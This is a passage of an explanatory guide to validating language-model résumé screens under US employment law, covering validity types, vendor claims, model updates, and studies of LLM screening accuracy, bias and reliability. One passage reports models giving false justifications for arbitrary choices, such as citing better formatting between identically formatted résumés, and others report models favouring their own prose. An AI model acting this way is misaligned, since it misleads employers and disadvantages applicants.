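Writing another prompt for a language model takes almost no effort, so an employer can easily try many and keep the one that seems to work best. Suppose the hospital tries 20 scoring methods on the same nurses, and none of the scores is related to performance. If the scores are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the 5% level. Scores from similar prompts overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but the hospital would still be choosing partly by luck. The remedy is cross-validation, which means testing the chosen prompt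 on nurses whose data were not used to choose it.

None of this is possible if the screen records no scores. When a recruiter pastes résumés into a chatbot and asks who looks promising, the procedure is informal and unscored. If it has an adverse impact, the employer is expected to either remove the impact, turn the procedure into a scored one and validate it, or justify it in some other way.

### The applicants nobody hired

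The hospital can measure how well the nurses it hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. If it hired only people who scored above 70, everyone in the study has a score between 70 and 100, and the differences among those scores are small compared with everything else that affects the nurses' work. The correlation between score and performance is therefore lower than it would be among all applicants, an effect called range restriction.

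The standard correction for it, which goes back to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1903, is:

r_c = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here u is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. Some researchers define u as the inverse of this ratio. If the standard deviation is 15 points among applicants and 10 among hired nurses, u is 1.5, and an observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.30 / √1.05, or about 0.29.

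The formula assumes that the relationship between score and performance is a straight line with the same scatter at every score, including among people the hospital has never employed. It also assumes that the hospital chose people on the score alone. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this almost never happens, because employers also interview people and check references. Other formulas exist for those cases, and the paper recommends making no correction unless the employer trusts both of its standard deviations.

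An employer can also correct for noisy ratings by dividing r by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, the hospital's correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.26, and correcting that for range restriction gives 0.37. Together the two corrections nearly double the original correlation, so an auditor should ask for the uncorrected figure too.

Sackett and colleagues' main finding was that psychologists had overcorrected for range restriction for decades. About 80% of the studies they reviewed were concurrent, meaning that researchers had tested people already in the job, whom employers had chosen by some other method. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired falls to 0.60 of its original value. If the employer instead hires by a method that correlates with the test at 0.5 or less, the standard deviation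 stays at 0.90 or more of its original value, unless the employer hires a tenth of applicants or fewer. Earlier researchers had corrected concurrent studies as if employers had hired on the test itself. For cognitive ability tests, the observed correlation was 0.28, the correction for noisy ratings raised it to 0.36, and the correction for range restriction raised it to 0.51.

Résumés make a concurrent study easier than most, because the hospital has probably kept those of the nurses it hired before it bought the screen. It can score them now and compare the scores with the ratings those nurses later earned. The study must use each nurse's original résumé and include nurses who have since left, so that it doesn't cover only those who stayed. Range restriction may be larger here than in most concurrent studies, because the recruiters who hired these nurses read the same résumés. According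 to Sackett and colleagues, range restriction starts to matter when the old selection method and the new score have a correlation of about 0.70.

The hospital can get direct evidence about people below the cutoff only by letting some of them through. It could interview a random few and hire those who do well. The Guidelines do not require an employer to hire anyone for a study, and I know of no rule that would make a hospital take that risk with intensive-care patients. An employer filling less dangerous jobs would risk little by doing this.

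### How well résumé facts predict performance

Until an employer has its own study, the best guide is research on the facts and judgments a résumé screen might use. The table gives the correlations with job performance that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998 and the re-estimates by Sackett and colleagues. It also shows how many standard deviations higher White people score than Black people, on average, on each measure.

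| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Re-estimate | White–Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Biographical questionnaire, weighted by performance data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Biographical questionnaire, weighted by judgment | – | 0.22 | 0.33 |
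| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

Years of experience is one of the easiest things for a screen to read off a résumé, but it comes last as a predictor of job performance. At a correlation of 0.07, the more experienced of two applicants would be the better performer about 52% of the time. The 0.07 figure comes from a 2019 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of experience that people had before they were hired. The older figure of 0.18 measured whether employees who had been in their current job longer performed better.

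Correcting the estimate for range restriction would barely change it, since the average u was 1.05 in the only three studies that reported the necessary data. The estimate also varies between settings and would be −0.07 or lower in about a tenth of them.

A cutoff on years of experience can do a lot of harm while providing little information. If Black applicants average 0.49 standard deviations less experience than White applicants, and experience is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a cutoff that passes half of White applicants passes 31% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.62. Some of the gaps in the table come from people already in jobs, so the gap among applicants may differ. The 0.07 figure is only for years of experience, so having done a particular task, such as caring for patients on ventilators, could predict more.

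In the method closest to résumé scoring, trained raters judge applicants' accounts of their past achievements. Sackett and colleagues found no usable estimate of its validity. The often-quoted correlation of 0.45 comes from five studies in a 1979 technical report that they could not obtain.

Biographical questionnaires offer a rough comparison. Some researchers weight the answers by how well each one predicted performance among past employees, while others have experts decide which answers should matter. The first approach predicts performance much better, with a validity of 0.38 against 0.22, and the difference remained in 18 studies that applied both to the same questions. A language model following a prompt resembles the second approach because it applies a description of a good nurse that somebody wrote or that it generated, without data on which nurses did well.

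Some researchers dispute these averages, arguing that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can but doubt that it often does, and their test of an extreme case raised the estimates by 0.02 on average. Variation between workplaces is a bigger worry. For structured interviews, validity ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, so even a method with a good average needs checking locally.

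### Whether the prompt can prove content validity

Content validity is evidence that a procedure tests a representative sample of the job's work. A typing test for typists is the classic example. This kind of evidence doesn't require performance ratings, which makes it attractive to an employer with only 12 nurses.

When an employer scores the training and experience on a résumé instead of a sample of the applicant's work, the EEOC's Guidelines require it to show that specific things the applicant did or learned resemble specific things the job requires. A hospital hiring an intensive-care nurse could count two years of adjusting ventilators on another ward, even if most of that ward's work was different. It could count two years of "healthcare experience" only if it identified which parts of that experience resemble the job.

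A prompt that lists the job's requirements can be part of a case for content validity, but it is not enough by itself. The list has to come from a job analysis, and each item has to be something a new nurse needs from the start. The hospital then has to show that the score follows the list, because a model given "ventilator experience" in the prompt may still give extra credit for fluent prose or a famous hospital. To check this, experienced nurses can score a few hundred résumés by hand against the same list, and the auditor can compare their scores with the model's. The auditor can also delete one listed qualification at a time to see whether the score falls, and change details that are not on the list to see whether it stays the same.

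A language model may score the same résumé differently on a second run, so the hospital also needs to follow the Guidelines' advice to score people under standardized conditions and, where feasible, estimate how reliable the scores are.

To rank applicants by their score on a checklist of minimum qualifications, a hospital would have to show that applicants with higher scores are likely to do better work, and that the score measures what separates good nurses from adequate ones. Good and adequate nurses both hold licences, so a licence does not distinguish them. Such a checklist may therefore justify passing or failing applicants, but not ranking them to pick the top fifty.

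Many prompts also ask about traits that, according to the agencies, an employer cannot support mainly with content validity. These include intelligence, aptitude, personality, common sense, judgment and leadership. If a prompt asks whether the applicant "shows leadership", the hospital needs a different kind of proof, which is harder to produce.

### Traits inferred from a résumé

Construct validity is evidence that a procedure measures a trait that has been shown to matter for the job. Suppose the screen rates conscientiousness from 1 to 10. The hospital would first need a job analysis showing that some critical part of the work depends on conscientiousness, and a definition that separates it from traits such as neatness. It would then need evidence that the model's ratings agree with established tests of conscientiousness, and that conscientious nurses do that part of the work better.

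For that last step, the Guidelines require at least one criterion-related study, either done at the hospital or borrowed from a similar job. An employer with too few hires for such a study therefore gains little by turning to construct validity. In 1978 the agencies called the effort to show construct validity "extensive and arduous" and warned that there was little research on using this approach in employment.

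Many screens return only an overall "fit" score. Nobody has defined fit, so there is no trait to validate and no list of tasks to compare it with. The only remaining way to prove that the screen is related to the job is to show that people with higher fit scores do better work.

### One body of evidence

The Guidelines treat the three forms as separate routes, so an employer picks one and meets its technical requirements. This approach came from the 1974 professional standards. The 2014 *Standards* instead treat validity as a single judgment about how well the evidence supports a particular use of a score. They list five sources of evidence: the content of the test, how people arrive at their answers, how the parts of the test fit together, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of testing. SIOP revised its *Principles* to be consistent with the 2014 *Standards*.

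The change affects what evidence an employer should collect. On the older view, the hospital needed only to have nurses approve its checklist. On the newer view, the checklist is one piece of evidence, and a correlation of zero between scores and performance would count heavily against the screen. How the model reaches a score matters too, so a finding that it rewards polished prose weakens the case for the screen even if the prompt never mentions prose.

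The documents also differ on when an employer can rely on validity evidence from other workplaces. SIOP's *Principles* allow an employer to use meta-analyses showing that a type of test predicts performance across many workplaces, while the Guidelines require the employer to match its own job to the job in the study. The difference is smaller than it seems, because the agencies also promised in 1978 to consider new validation strategies as the profession accepted them. It hardly matters yet for language-model screens. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues were still waiting for enough validity studies to compare newer AI-based methods with older ones.

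### Borrowed studies and vendors' claims

A hospital with 12 nurses may rely on another employer's criterion-related study if it meets three conditions in section 7 of the Guidelines. The study must clearly show that the procedure is valid. Job analyses at both places must show that people perform substantially the same major work behaviors. The study must also have examined whether the scores work fairly for each racial, ethnic and sex group that makes up a significant part of the hospital's labor market. An employer that can't run its own fairness study may use a study without this evidence for the time being. The hospital can't rely on the study if anything else about the two workplaces is likely to change the result significantly.

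An employer that relies on another employer's validity study of a language-model screen must also ask whether it is using the same procedure. Two hospitals may buy the same product but write different prompts or use different résumé parsers. A study of one hospital's scores is then evidence about that hospital's combination of prompt, parser, model and cutoff.

Vendors' marketing does not count as proof. Section 9 rules out a procedure's reputation, its name, promotional literature, testimonials, sellers' credentials and figures on how many customers use it. A label such as "communication skills: 8" does not show that the number measures communication. The EEOC and its partners did not anticipate the common claim that a screen agrees with recruiters 90% of the time, but that isn't proof either, because recruiters' choices are not job performance. Unstructured interviews, which also rest on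 recruiters' impressions, are among the weaker predictors in the table.

Before buying, the employer should make sure that the vendor has the underlying evidence and will hand it over if an agency asks.

### Justifying the cutoff

Even when a score is valid, an employer may be unable to justify its cutoff. Under section 5H, a cutoff should normally match what the employer can expect of acceptably proficient workers. The hospital can check this with the archived résumés. If a cutoff of 70 would have rejected 40% of the nurses whose work its supervisors consider satisfactory, the cutoff is higher than the job requires.

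Employers that receive thousands of applications usually want a higher cutoff score to shorten the list. The agencies allow one if the employer ranks applicants using a properly validated procedure and those below the cutoff would have little chance of being hired. The employer should still consider how much adverse impact the higher cutoff adds. A hospital whose evidence supports only pass/fail use of its screen can't use this exception.

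### Whether a score predicts equally well for every group

A score can predict performance on average and still mislead about one group. Psychologists call this differential prediction, and they test for it by fitting an equation to the nurses' records:

performance = a + b·score + c·group + d·(score × group)

Group is 1 for Black nurses and 0 for White nurses. If c and d are both zero, a given score predicts the same performance for either group. Suppose instead that a is 1.0, b is 0.03, c is 0.3 and d is zero, with performance rated from 1 to 5. A White nurse who scored 70 would have an expected rating of 3.1, and a Black nurse with the same score would have an expected rating of 3.4. A Black nurse who scored 60 would have the same expected rating as the White nurse who scored 70. A cutoff of 70 would reject Black applicants who are expected to perform as well as White applicants it accepts.

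If d is not zero, the score is more informative for one group than for the other. This could happen if the model scores applicants from large teaching hospitals more accurately than applicants from small clinics, and the groups differ in where they tend to have worked.

The agencies call the first pattern unfairness, and expect employers to look for it where a screen has an adverse impact and a study is feasible. They accept that small employers usually can't run such a study. Even 194 hires may be too few. If 44 of them are Black and the true difference at a given score is 0.3 standard deviations of performance, the hospital would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. Vendors have data from many clients, so they are better placed to run the test.

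An employer that finds unfairness may revise or replace the screen. The Guidelines also allow the employer to change how it uses the scores, so that people's chances of being selected match their chances of doing the job well. But in 1991 Congress barred employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex, so revising the screen is safer.

This test depends on unbiased ratings even more than the others do. If supervisors rate Black nurses 0.3 points too low, the equation in the example would give c = 0, and the screen would appear to treat both groups alike.

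### When the vendor updates the model

A vendor can replace the language model behind a screen overnight, and the same résumé may then get a different score. The Guidelines set no expiry date for a validity study. They leave the employer to decide whether a study is out of date by weighing changes in the job, the labor market and the method of validation. A new model is a stronger reason to review the study than any of these, because it changes the procedure that the study tested.

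Vendors may offer reassurance in the form of a high correlation between old and new scores. This proves less than it appears to. If the old score correlated with performance at r and the new score correlates with the old one at q, the new score's correlation with performance can lie anywhere in this range:

rq ± √((1 − r²)(1 − q²))

If the old version's scores have a correlation of r = 0.20 with job performance and q = 0.90 with the new version's scores, the new version's correlation with job performance could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.61. If the versions differ only by random noise, it will be 0.18, close to the old value. But if the new model has started to reward something unrelated to nursing, such as length, the old study will not reveal it. Even at q = 0.99, the lower limit is 0.06.

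A better check is to keep the résumés and performance ratings from the original study and score the résumés with the new version. Within hours, the hospital gets a new correlation between scores and ratings and new pass rates for each group. It should also recheck the cutoff, because if the new version scores everyone five points higher, a cutoff of 70 will pass applicants who would have scored 65 before. If the hospital reuses the same nurses for every update, it will gradually tune the screen to them, so it needs to keep adding recent hires.

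The hospital can keep using the screen in the meantime only if it already has substantial evidence of validity and a study under way to supply the rest. If the study does not show that the screen is valid, the hospital cannot defend itself by arguing that interim use was allowed.

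## Do language-model screens pick the better candidate?

A hospital with 12 nurses may never hire enough people for a validity study, but it can run a more basic check on pairs of applicants in which one has every qualification the other has, plus one more. A useful screen should rank the more qualified applicant first. Castleman and colleagues turned this idea into a test that any employer can repeat with its own job descriptions.

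### Résumés with a known answer

The researchers collected 186 job descriptions under 25 job titles from companies that recruit through Greenhouse, mostly for technology and sales jobs. A language model sorted each description's qualifications into required and preferred ones, then wrote a base résumé that met only the requirements. It created weaker candidates by removing one, two or three required qualifications at random, and stronger ones by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications. The researchers used both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to write the résumés so the results would not depend on one model's style. They also read 80 of the résumé pairs themselves.

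Nine models then compared the résumés in pairs, and could pick either candidate or abstain. The correct-choice rate is the share of pairs in which a model picked the candidate designed to be better qualified, so abstentions count as incorrect. Choosing by coin toss would score 50% on average. In the table, the lower figure in each range is for résumés that Claude wrote and the higher is for résumés that Gemini wrote.

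| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
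| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

The best models almost never missed a difference of three qualifications. The first column is probably closer to what a recruiter for a competitive job faces, since many applicants near the cutoff will have similar résumés.

Most errors were abstentions. The median model abstained in 93% of its errors and picked the weaker candidate in the other 7%. The correct-choice rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error. On résumés for software engineers, Llama 3.1 8B picked the stronger candidate in 74% of pairs and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 72%. But the smaller model picked the weaker candidate in 14% of pairs, while the larger one did so in only 2% and abstained in the remaining 26%.

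Castleman and colleagues argue that models should abstain in close cases, because a wrong choice denies a qualified person the job. That helps only if someone then reads both résumés. If an employer instead tossed a coin whenever GPT-4o-mini abstained on a pair that differs by one qualification, it would pick the better candidate about 76% of the time, assuming that 93% of the model's misses on these pairs are abstentions.

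The nine models did worse outside the original set of jobs. Their average correct-choice rate was 6 points lower for nurse practitioners than for software engineers. The researchers also tested real résumés that people had posted on Reddit for advice, adding and removing qualifications in the same way. The average correct-choice rate fell by 9 points, and abstentions rose by 10. GPT-5's rate fell from 94% to 87%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 72% to 43%. These figures are rough because the researchers used at most ten such résumés per role.

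Where a qualification appeared in the résumé also seemed to matter. The average rate was 66% when the only difference was in the summary at the top and 83% when it was in the body. However, only 28 pairs differed just in the summary, and nearly all of them involved soft skills such as curiosity, which may be harder to recognize anywhere in a résumé.

When two candidates were equally qualified, the correct answer was to abstain. GPT-5 abstained on 98% of these pairs for software engineers and 84% for nurse practitioners, while Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 18% and 23%. When models chose a candidate anyway, they sometimes gave false reasons, such as better formatting when the two résumés were formatted similarly.

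These unjustified choices favored White men least. When an award or a professional association indicated race and sex, models picked a White man over an equally qualified candidate in 14% of pairs, compared with an average of 24% for White women, Black women and Black men. When only names differed, the rates were 10% for White men and 11% or 12% for the other groups. When the models had to choose, they also selected White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference and the pattern weakened or reversed for a sales job that required German.

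The paper reports one result in the other direction, in which models that could abstain picked White software engineers more often than Black ones. But for every model, the figures behind this result are identical to those comparing men with women, so they are probably a copying mistake. In the corresponding figures for nurse practitioners, models picked Black candidates more often. GPT-4o-mini, for example, chose the Black candidate in 42% of pairs and the White candidate in 21%.

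### What a correct choice proves

Castleman and colleagues call their measure "criterion validity", but criterion-related validity under the Guidelines requires a measure of job performance. The experiment had no such measure, and its answer key came from the job posting. A high correct-choice rate therefore shows that a model's choices reflect the qualifications an employer listed. This could support a case for content validity if the list came from a job analysis.

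A model could have a perfect correct-choice rate and still be nearly useless at predicting job performance. If a posting asks for five years of experience, a model that always prefers an applicant with five years to an otherwise identical one with four would be right every time by this test, but years of experience barely predict performance.

The test also leaves out the hardest decisions, because it has a right answer only when one candidate has every qualification the other has and at least one more. Two real nurses are more likely to each have something the other lacks. One may have worked with ventilators while the other holds a pediatric certificate, and the test can't show which of them is the better candidate.

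Sometimes the answer key is doubtful. In one pair, one candidate had a computer science degree and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained, which counted as an error. But the posting listed the qualification as a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", so abstaining may have been right if the second candidate's work history was enough.

The paper calls its figures conservative in one place and optimistic compared with real hiring in another. The second description fits the evidence better, because the figures fell on real résumés.

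### Screens that match keywords

In mid-2025, Webster tested whether 13 versions of eight free consumer platforms could at least detect that a résumé was for the wrong job. Webster wrote one résumé each for a finance director, a human-resources manager and a head of fraud prevention, then had every model rate each résumé for all three jobs.

The fast version of ChatGPT gave the human-resources résumé 83 out of 100 for the human-resources job, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. The fast version of Grok gave the same résumés 92, 92 and 89. In Webster's analysis, whether the résumé matched the job explained 79% of the variation in ChatGPT's scores and none of the variation in Grok's.

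Grok could not tell a finance manager from a human-resources manager. An auditor who ran only the name test would still have certified it as fair, because changing the name did not change its average score for either the finance or the human-resources résumé.

A second experiment suggests why. Webster wrote two résumés for restaurant and service workers who were clearly unqualified for the finance director job. One was well written. The other was full of absurdly used finance terms, such as a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. Grok rated the first 15 and the second 92. The slower version of Mistral's LeChat rated them 10 and 89.5. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini rated both résumés low, and ChatGPT's response compared the second to satire.

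Grok could reject an obviously unsuitable résumé, but it apparently did so by looking for the vocabulary of the job. Corporate résumés share much of that vocabulary, which would explain why Grok rated all three managers alike. An employer can run Webster's test in an afternoon to check for gross failure, but with one résumé per job, it cannot rank the better platforms.

### Newer models and the form of the answer

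The models Castleman and Webster tested, nine of them in Castleman's case, are all now at least a generation old. In November 2026 *Can AI Judge You?* applied Castleman's method to four newer open models, using résumés that GPT-5.6 wrote for 14 jobs in India. The résumés were meant to have a clear winner, and the fifteen experts in the relevant fields who reviewed the materials agreed with the intended order of the candidates 81% of the time on average.

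The newer models still missed large differences in qualifications, but they missed fewer when researchers asked for a score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. For a backend software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the base résumé an average score of 72.0. After the researchers removed three required qualifications, the average fell to 59.5. But when they asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted the weakened résumé all 20 times.

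Having the models mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear did not reliably solve the problem. All four reliably noticed added qualifications, but when the researchers removed three required ones, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the gaps and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. A model's checklist therefore needs the same manual check as an overall score.

Scores from different models are not interchangeable. The score cutoff that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B.

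### Recruiters' ratings and past hiring

An auditor can also compare a screen with human decisions about real applicants. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's ratings of 736 résumés with human ratings. The two correlated only slightly, and the researchers concluded that the ratings were not interchangeable.

A low correlation between a screen's scores and recruiters' ratings does not show which of the two is wrong. Recruiters also disagree with one another. The three professionals who checked Webster's résumés put them in the same order but gave quite different scores. High agreement would not show much about job performance either. If a screen's scores correlate at 0.5 with recruiters' ratings, and those ratings correlate at 0.2 with job performance, then by the formula given earlier for updated models, the correlation between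 the screen's scores and performance could be anywhere from −0.75 to 0.95.

Hiring outcomes are closer to what an employer wants to know. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general-purpose language models with Match Score, a product of the hiring-software company Eightfold. All four researchers work for Eightfold. The study used about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024, and counted a candidate as successful if they got at least an on-site interview. Every model received the same résumés with the names removed.

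The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful candidate gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language models had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.77, and Match Score had 0.85. Match Score also had smaller gaps between racial groups. With everyone at or above a model's median score counted as selected, Match Score's lowest impact ratio for race was 0.957, while the language models' lowest ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81.

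The accuracy result is plausible, even though Eightfold tested its own product on its own data and had an incentive to report a win. It trained Match Score on hiring data that showed which candidates recruiters choose, while the language models had only a prompt. *ConFit v3* (2026) reports similar results for newer models. On two real-world datasets, a model trained to match people with jobs outperformed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 working from prompts.

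Neither result shows that the trained model finds better workers. Interviews and offers are recruiters' decisions, and a model trained on them learns recruiters' mistakes along with their good judgment. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when they chose whom to interview, part of the 0.85 would also be circular, because the score would have helped cause the outcome it predicts.

The AUC also depends on who the unsuccessful candidates are. Iso and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.90 for GPT-4o and the later Llama models, compared with Anzenberg's 0.77. The difference may arise because a test with many obvious mismatches produces a higher AUC, since telling an accountant from a welder is easier than choosing between two accountants. Sood, a student at Stanford, built the RecruitBench benchmark to avoid this problem. It tests whether a model can predict which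 candidates advanced to an interview, using only candidates whom professional recruiters had already picked out as plausible.

None of these studies measured how people performed after they were hired, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to link a language model's résumé scores to later job performance. Castleman and colleagues cite an older review of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments, which found that only one had published validation studies. An employer whose screen has adverse impact therefore has no published study to rely on and must produce its own evidence of job validity.

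### The same résumé, a different score

A score that varies widely from one run to the next cannot predict anything well. Psychologists call a score's consistency its reliability. A score's validity, measured as its correlation with job performance, cannot exceed the square root of its reliability.

Webster submitted each résumé three times and calculated the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between résumés rather than between runs. Ten of the 13 model versions had an intraclass correlation of at least 0.75, which researchers usually consider good. Grok's fast version had one of 0.083, which would limit its correlation with job performance to at most 0.29. Its scores for the same résumé hardly changed between runs, so its intraclass correlation was probably low because it gave nearly every résumé the same score.

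Good reliability still leaves people near the cutoff exposed to chance. The typical error in a single score is:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

If the hospital's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and a reliability of 0.80, the standard error of a single score is 6.7 points. A nurse whose average over many runs would be 73 has about a 33% chance of scoring below a cutoff of 70 on any one run. Averaging three runs would cut the chance to about 22%, at three times the cost.

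Averaging does not remove inconsistency caused by the prompt's wording or the model version. When Castleman and colleagues reworded their prompt by hand without changing its meaning, GPT-5's correct-choice rate on software-engineering résumés stayed at 94%, but Gemma 3 12B's fell from 96% to 69% because it abstained far more often. In Webster's audit, Gemini's slower reasoning version rated the underqualified fraud résumé nearly 30 points lower than the fast version did. Iso and colleagues found that Mistral's version 0.3 matched résumés to jobs less accurately than the older version 0.2.

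Most of the models Rozado tested favored whichever candidate came first, but newer models can favor the later one. In *Can AI Judge You?*, all four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The difference was 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the strongest did best when listed last. An employer therefore cannot correct for order without testing its own model. Scoring each résumé separately avoids the order effect.

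Scoring résumés separately does not stop their layout and style from affecting the result. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five versions: bullet points, paragraphs, padded text, more polished prose, and the jumbled text that a parser can produce. An automatic check discarded versions that changed the facts. Six small open models scored each remaining résumé on its own, and the researchers recorded how often changing the presentation changed the result of comparing two candidates.

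The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the stronger candidate higher 78% of the time, but 30% of its comparisons changed when the presentation changed. For the other models, between 29% and 46% of comparisons changed. In one model the researchers examined more closely, jumbled layout changed the most results (47%) and padding the fewest (25%).

These rates somewhat overstate the harm. A move into or out of a tie counted as a change, and about a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified candidates, for whom even a small change is bound to affect the result. The models were also far weaker than those behind current commercial products. But the hospital can easily copy the method by running the same nurses' résumés through its screen as PDFs, as plain text and in a two-column template, and counting how many cross the cutoff when the format changes.

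### Résumés written by a language model

Many applicants now have a language model write or polish their résumés, and the employer may use the same model to judge them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether using the same model as the employer gives applicants an advantage. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common, removed the summary at the top and had each of several models write a new one from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared two summaries of the same person, a human's and its own, and chose the better one.

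The researchers measured self-preference as the share of pairs in which the model chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the human one. After they adjusted for features of the writing such as length, tone and vocabulary, the larger models scored between 67% and 82%. GPT-4o scored 82%, which means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed no preference for its own summaries.

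The models might prefer their own summaries because those summaries are better. To check, the researchers asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still tended to choose their own summaries when the people had preferred the human one. This evidence is modest because each comparison had only three judges, but it is consistent with the statistical adjustment.

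"Self-preference" may be the wrong name for much of this, because the larger effect seems to be a preference for prose written by language models, whichever model wrote it. When GPT-4o compared its own summary with one by DeepSeek-V3, it tended to choose DeepSeek's. Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference for its own summaries over those of the other two models. Only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favored itself, by 12 to 16 points after adjustment. If the preference is this general, an applicant gains by using any good model, even if the employer uses a different one.

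The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on real hiring. The models saw only the summaries, without a job description or the rest of the résumé, so they had little to judge except the writing. The researchers also simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. In each, five people competed for four places, and each person appeared twice, once with each summary. Versions with a summary written by the judging model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting. But real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so style would matter less. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and Castleman's experiment cannot show whether later ones behave the same way, because the same writer produced both résumés in each pair.

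Xu and colleagues reduced the preference in two ways. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé lowered it from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. Taking a majority vote of the large model and two small ones lowered it to between 23% and 30% for all three large models.

The vote looks like the better remedy, but the researchers did not measure how it affected the quality of the choices. One of the two added voters was Llama 3.2 3B, which put the stronger candidate ahead only 55% of the time in Chen and Xiao's experiment. Two weak voters can outvote a strong one, so the panel may prefer its own prose less because it judges everything less well. An employer that tries the vote should measure how often the screen picks the stronger candidate before and after adding the voters.

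## Why fairness measures conflict, and what a good ratio can hide

A screen that passes every qualified candidate and nobody else can still fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for nursing jobs, and 50 people in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. The screen passes those 80 people. Its impact ratio is 30/50, or 0.60, and the gap is statistically significant (z = 2.9).

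A screen that ignores the résumés and passes 40 people from each group at random has a ratio of 1.0. It is also useless, because on average 48 of the 80 people it passes are unqualified.

The employer could instead keep the perfect ranking and pass 40 people from each group. The ratio is again 1.0, but the screen now rejects 10 qualified people in group A and passes 10 unqualified people in group B.

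### Three meanings of "fair"

Whether these screens look fair depends on what the auditor compares. If she compares selection rates, a fair screen passes the same share of each group. The four-fifths rule is a loose version of this standard. If she compares error rates, a fair screen rejects the same share of qualified people in each group and passes the same share of unqualified people. If she compares what the scores mean, a fair screen is one where people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to, and people who pass are also equally likely to be qualified across groups. The differential prediction test in the discussion of job validity checks for this.

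The table adds two imperfect screens to the three above. Each pair of figures gives group A first.

| Screen | People passed | Impact ratio | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people passed | Share of passes who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50, 30 | 0.60 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Random | 40, 40 | 1.00 | 60%, 60% | 40%, 40% | 50%, 30% |
| Perfect ranking, 40 from each group | 40, 40 | 1.00 | 20%, 0% | 0%, 14% | 100%, 75% |
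| Imperfect, a pass means the same | 50, 30 | 0.60 | 20%, 20% | 20%, 9% | 80%, 80% |
| Imperfect, equal error rates | 50, 38 | 0.76 | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 63% |

No row has equal figures in every column. The perfect screen comes closest, since only its selection rates differ.

### What no screen can do

The proofs that these standards conflict grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, software that estimates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS had labeled Black defendants who did not reoffend high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was correct equally often for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true. In ProPublica's Florida data, 51% of Black and 39%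 of White defendants reoffended. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose labels are equally reliable for both must make errors at different rates.

Her equation, translated to hiring, is:

share of unqualified people who pass = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

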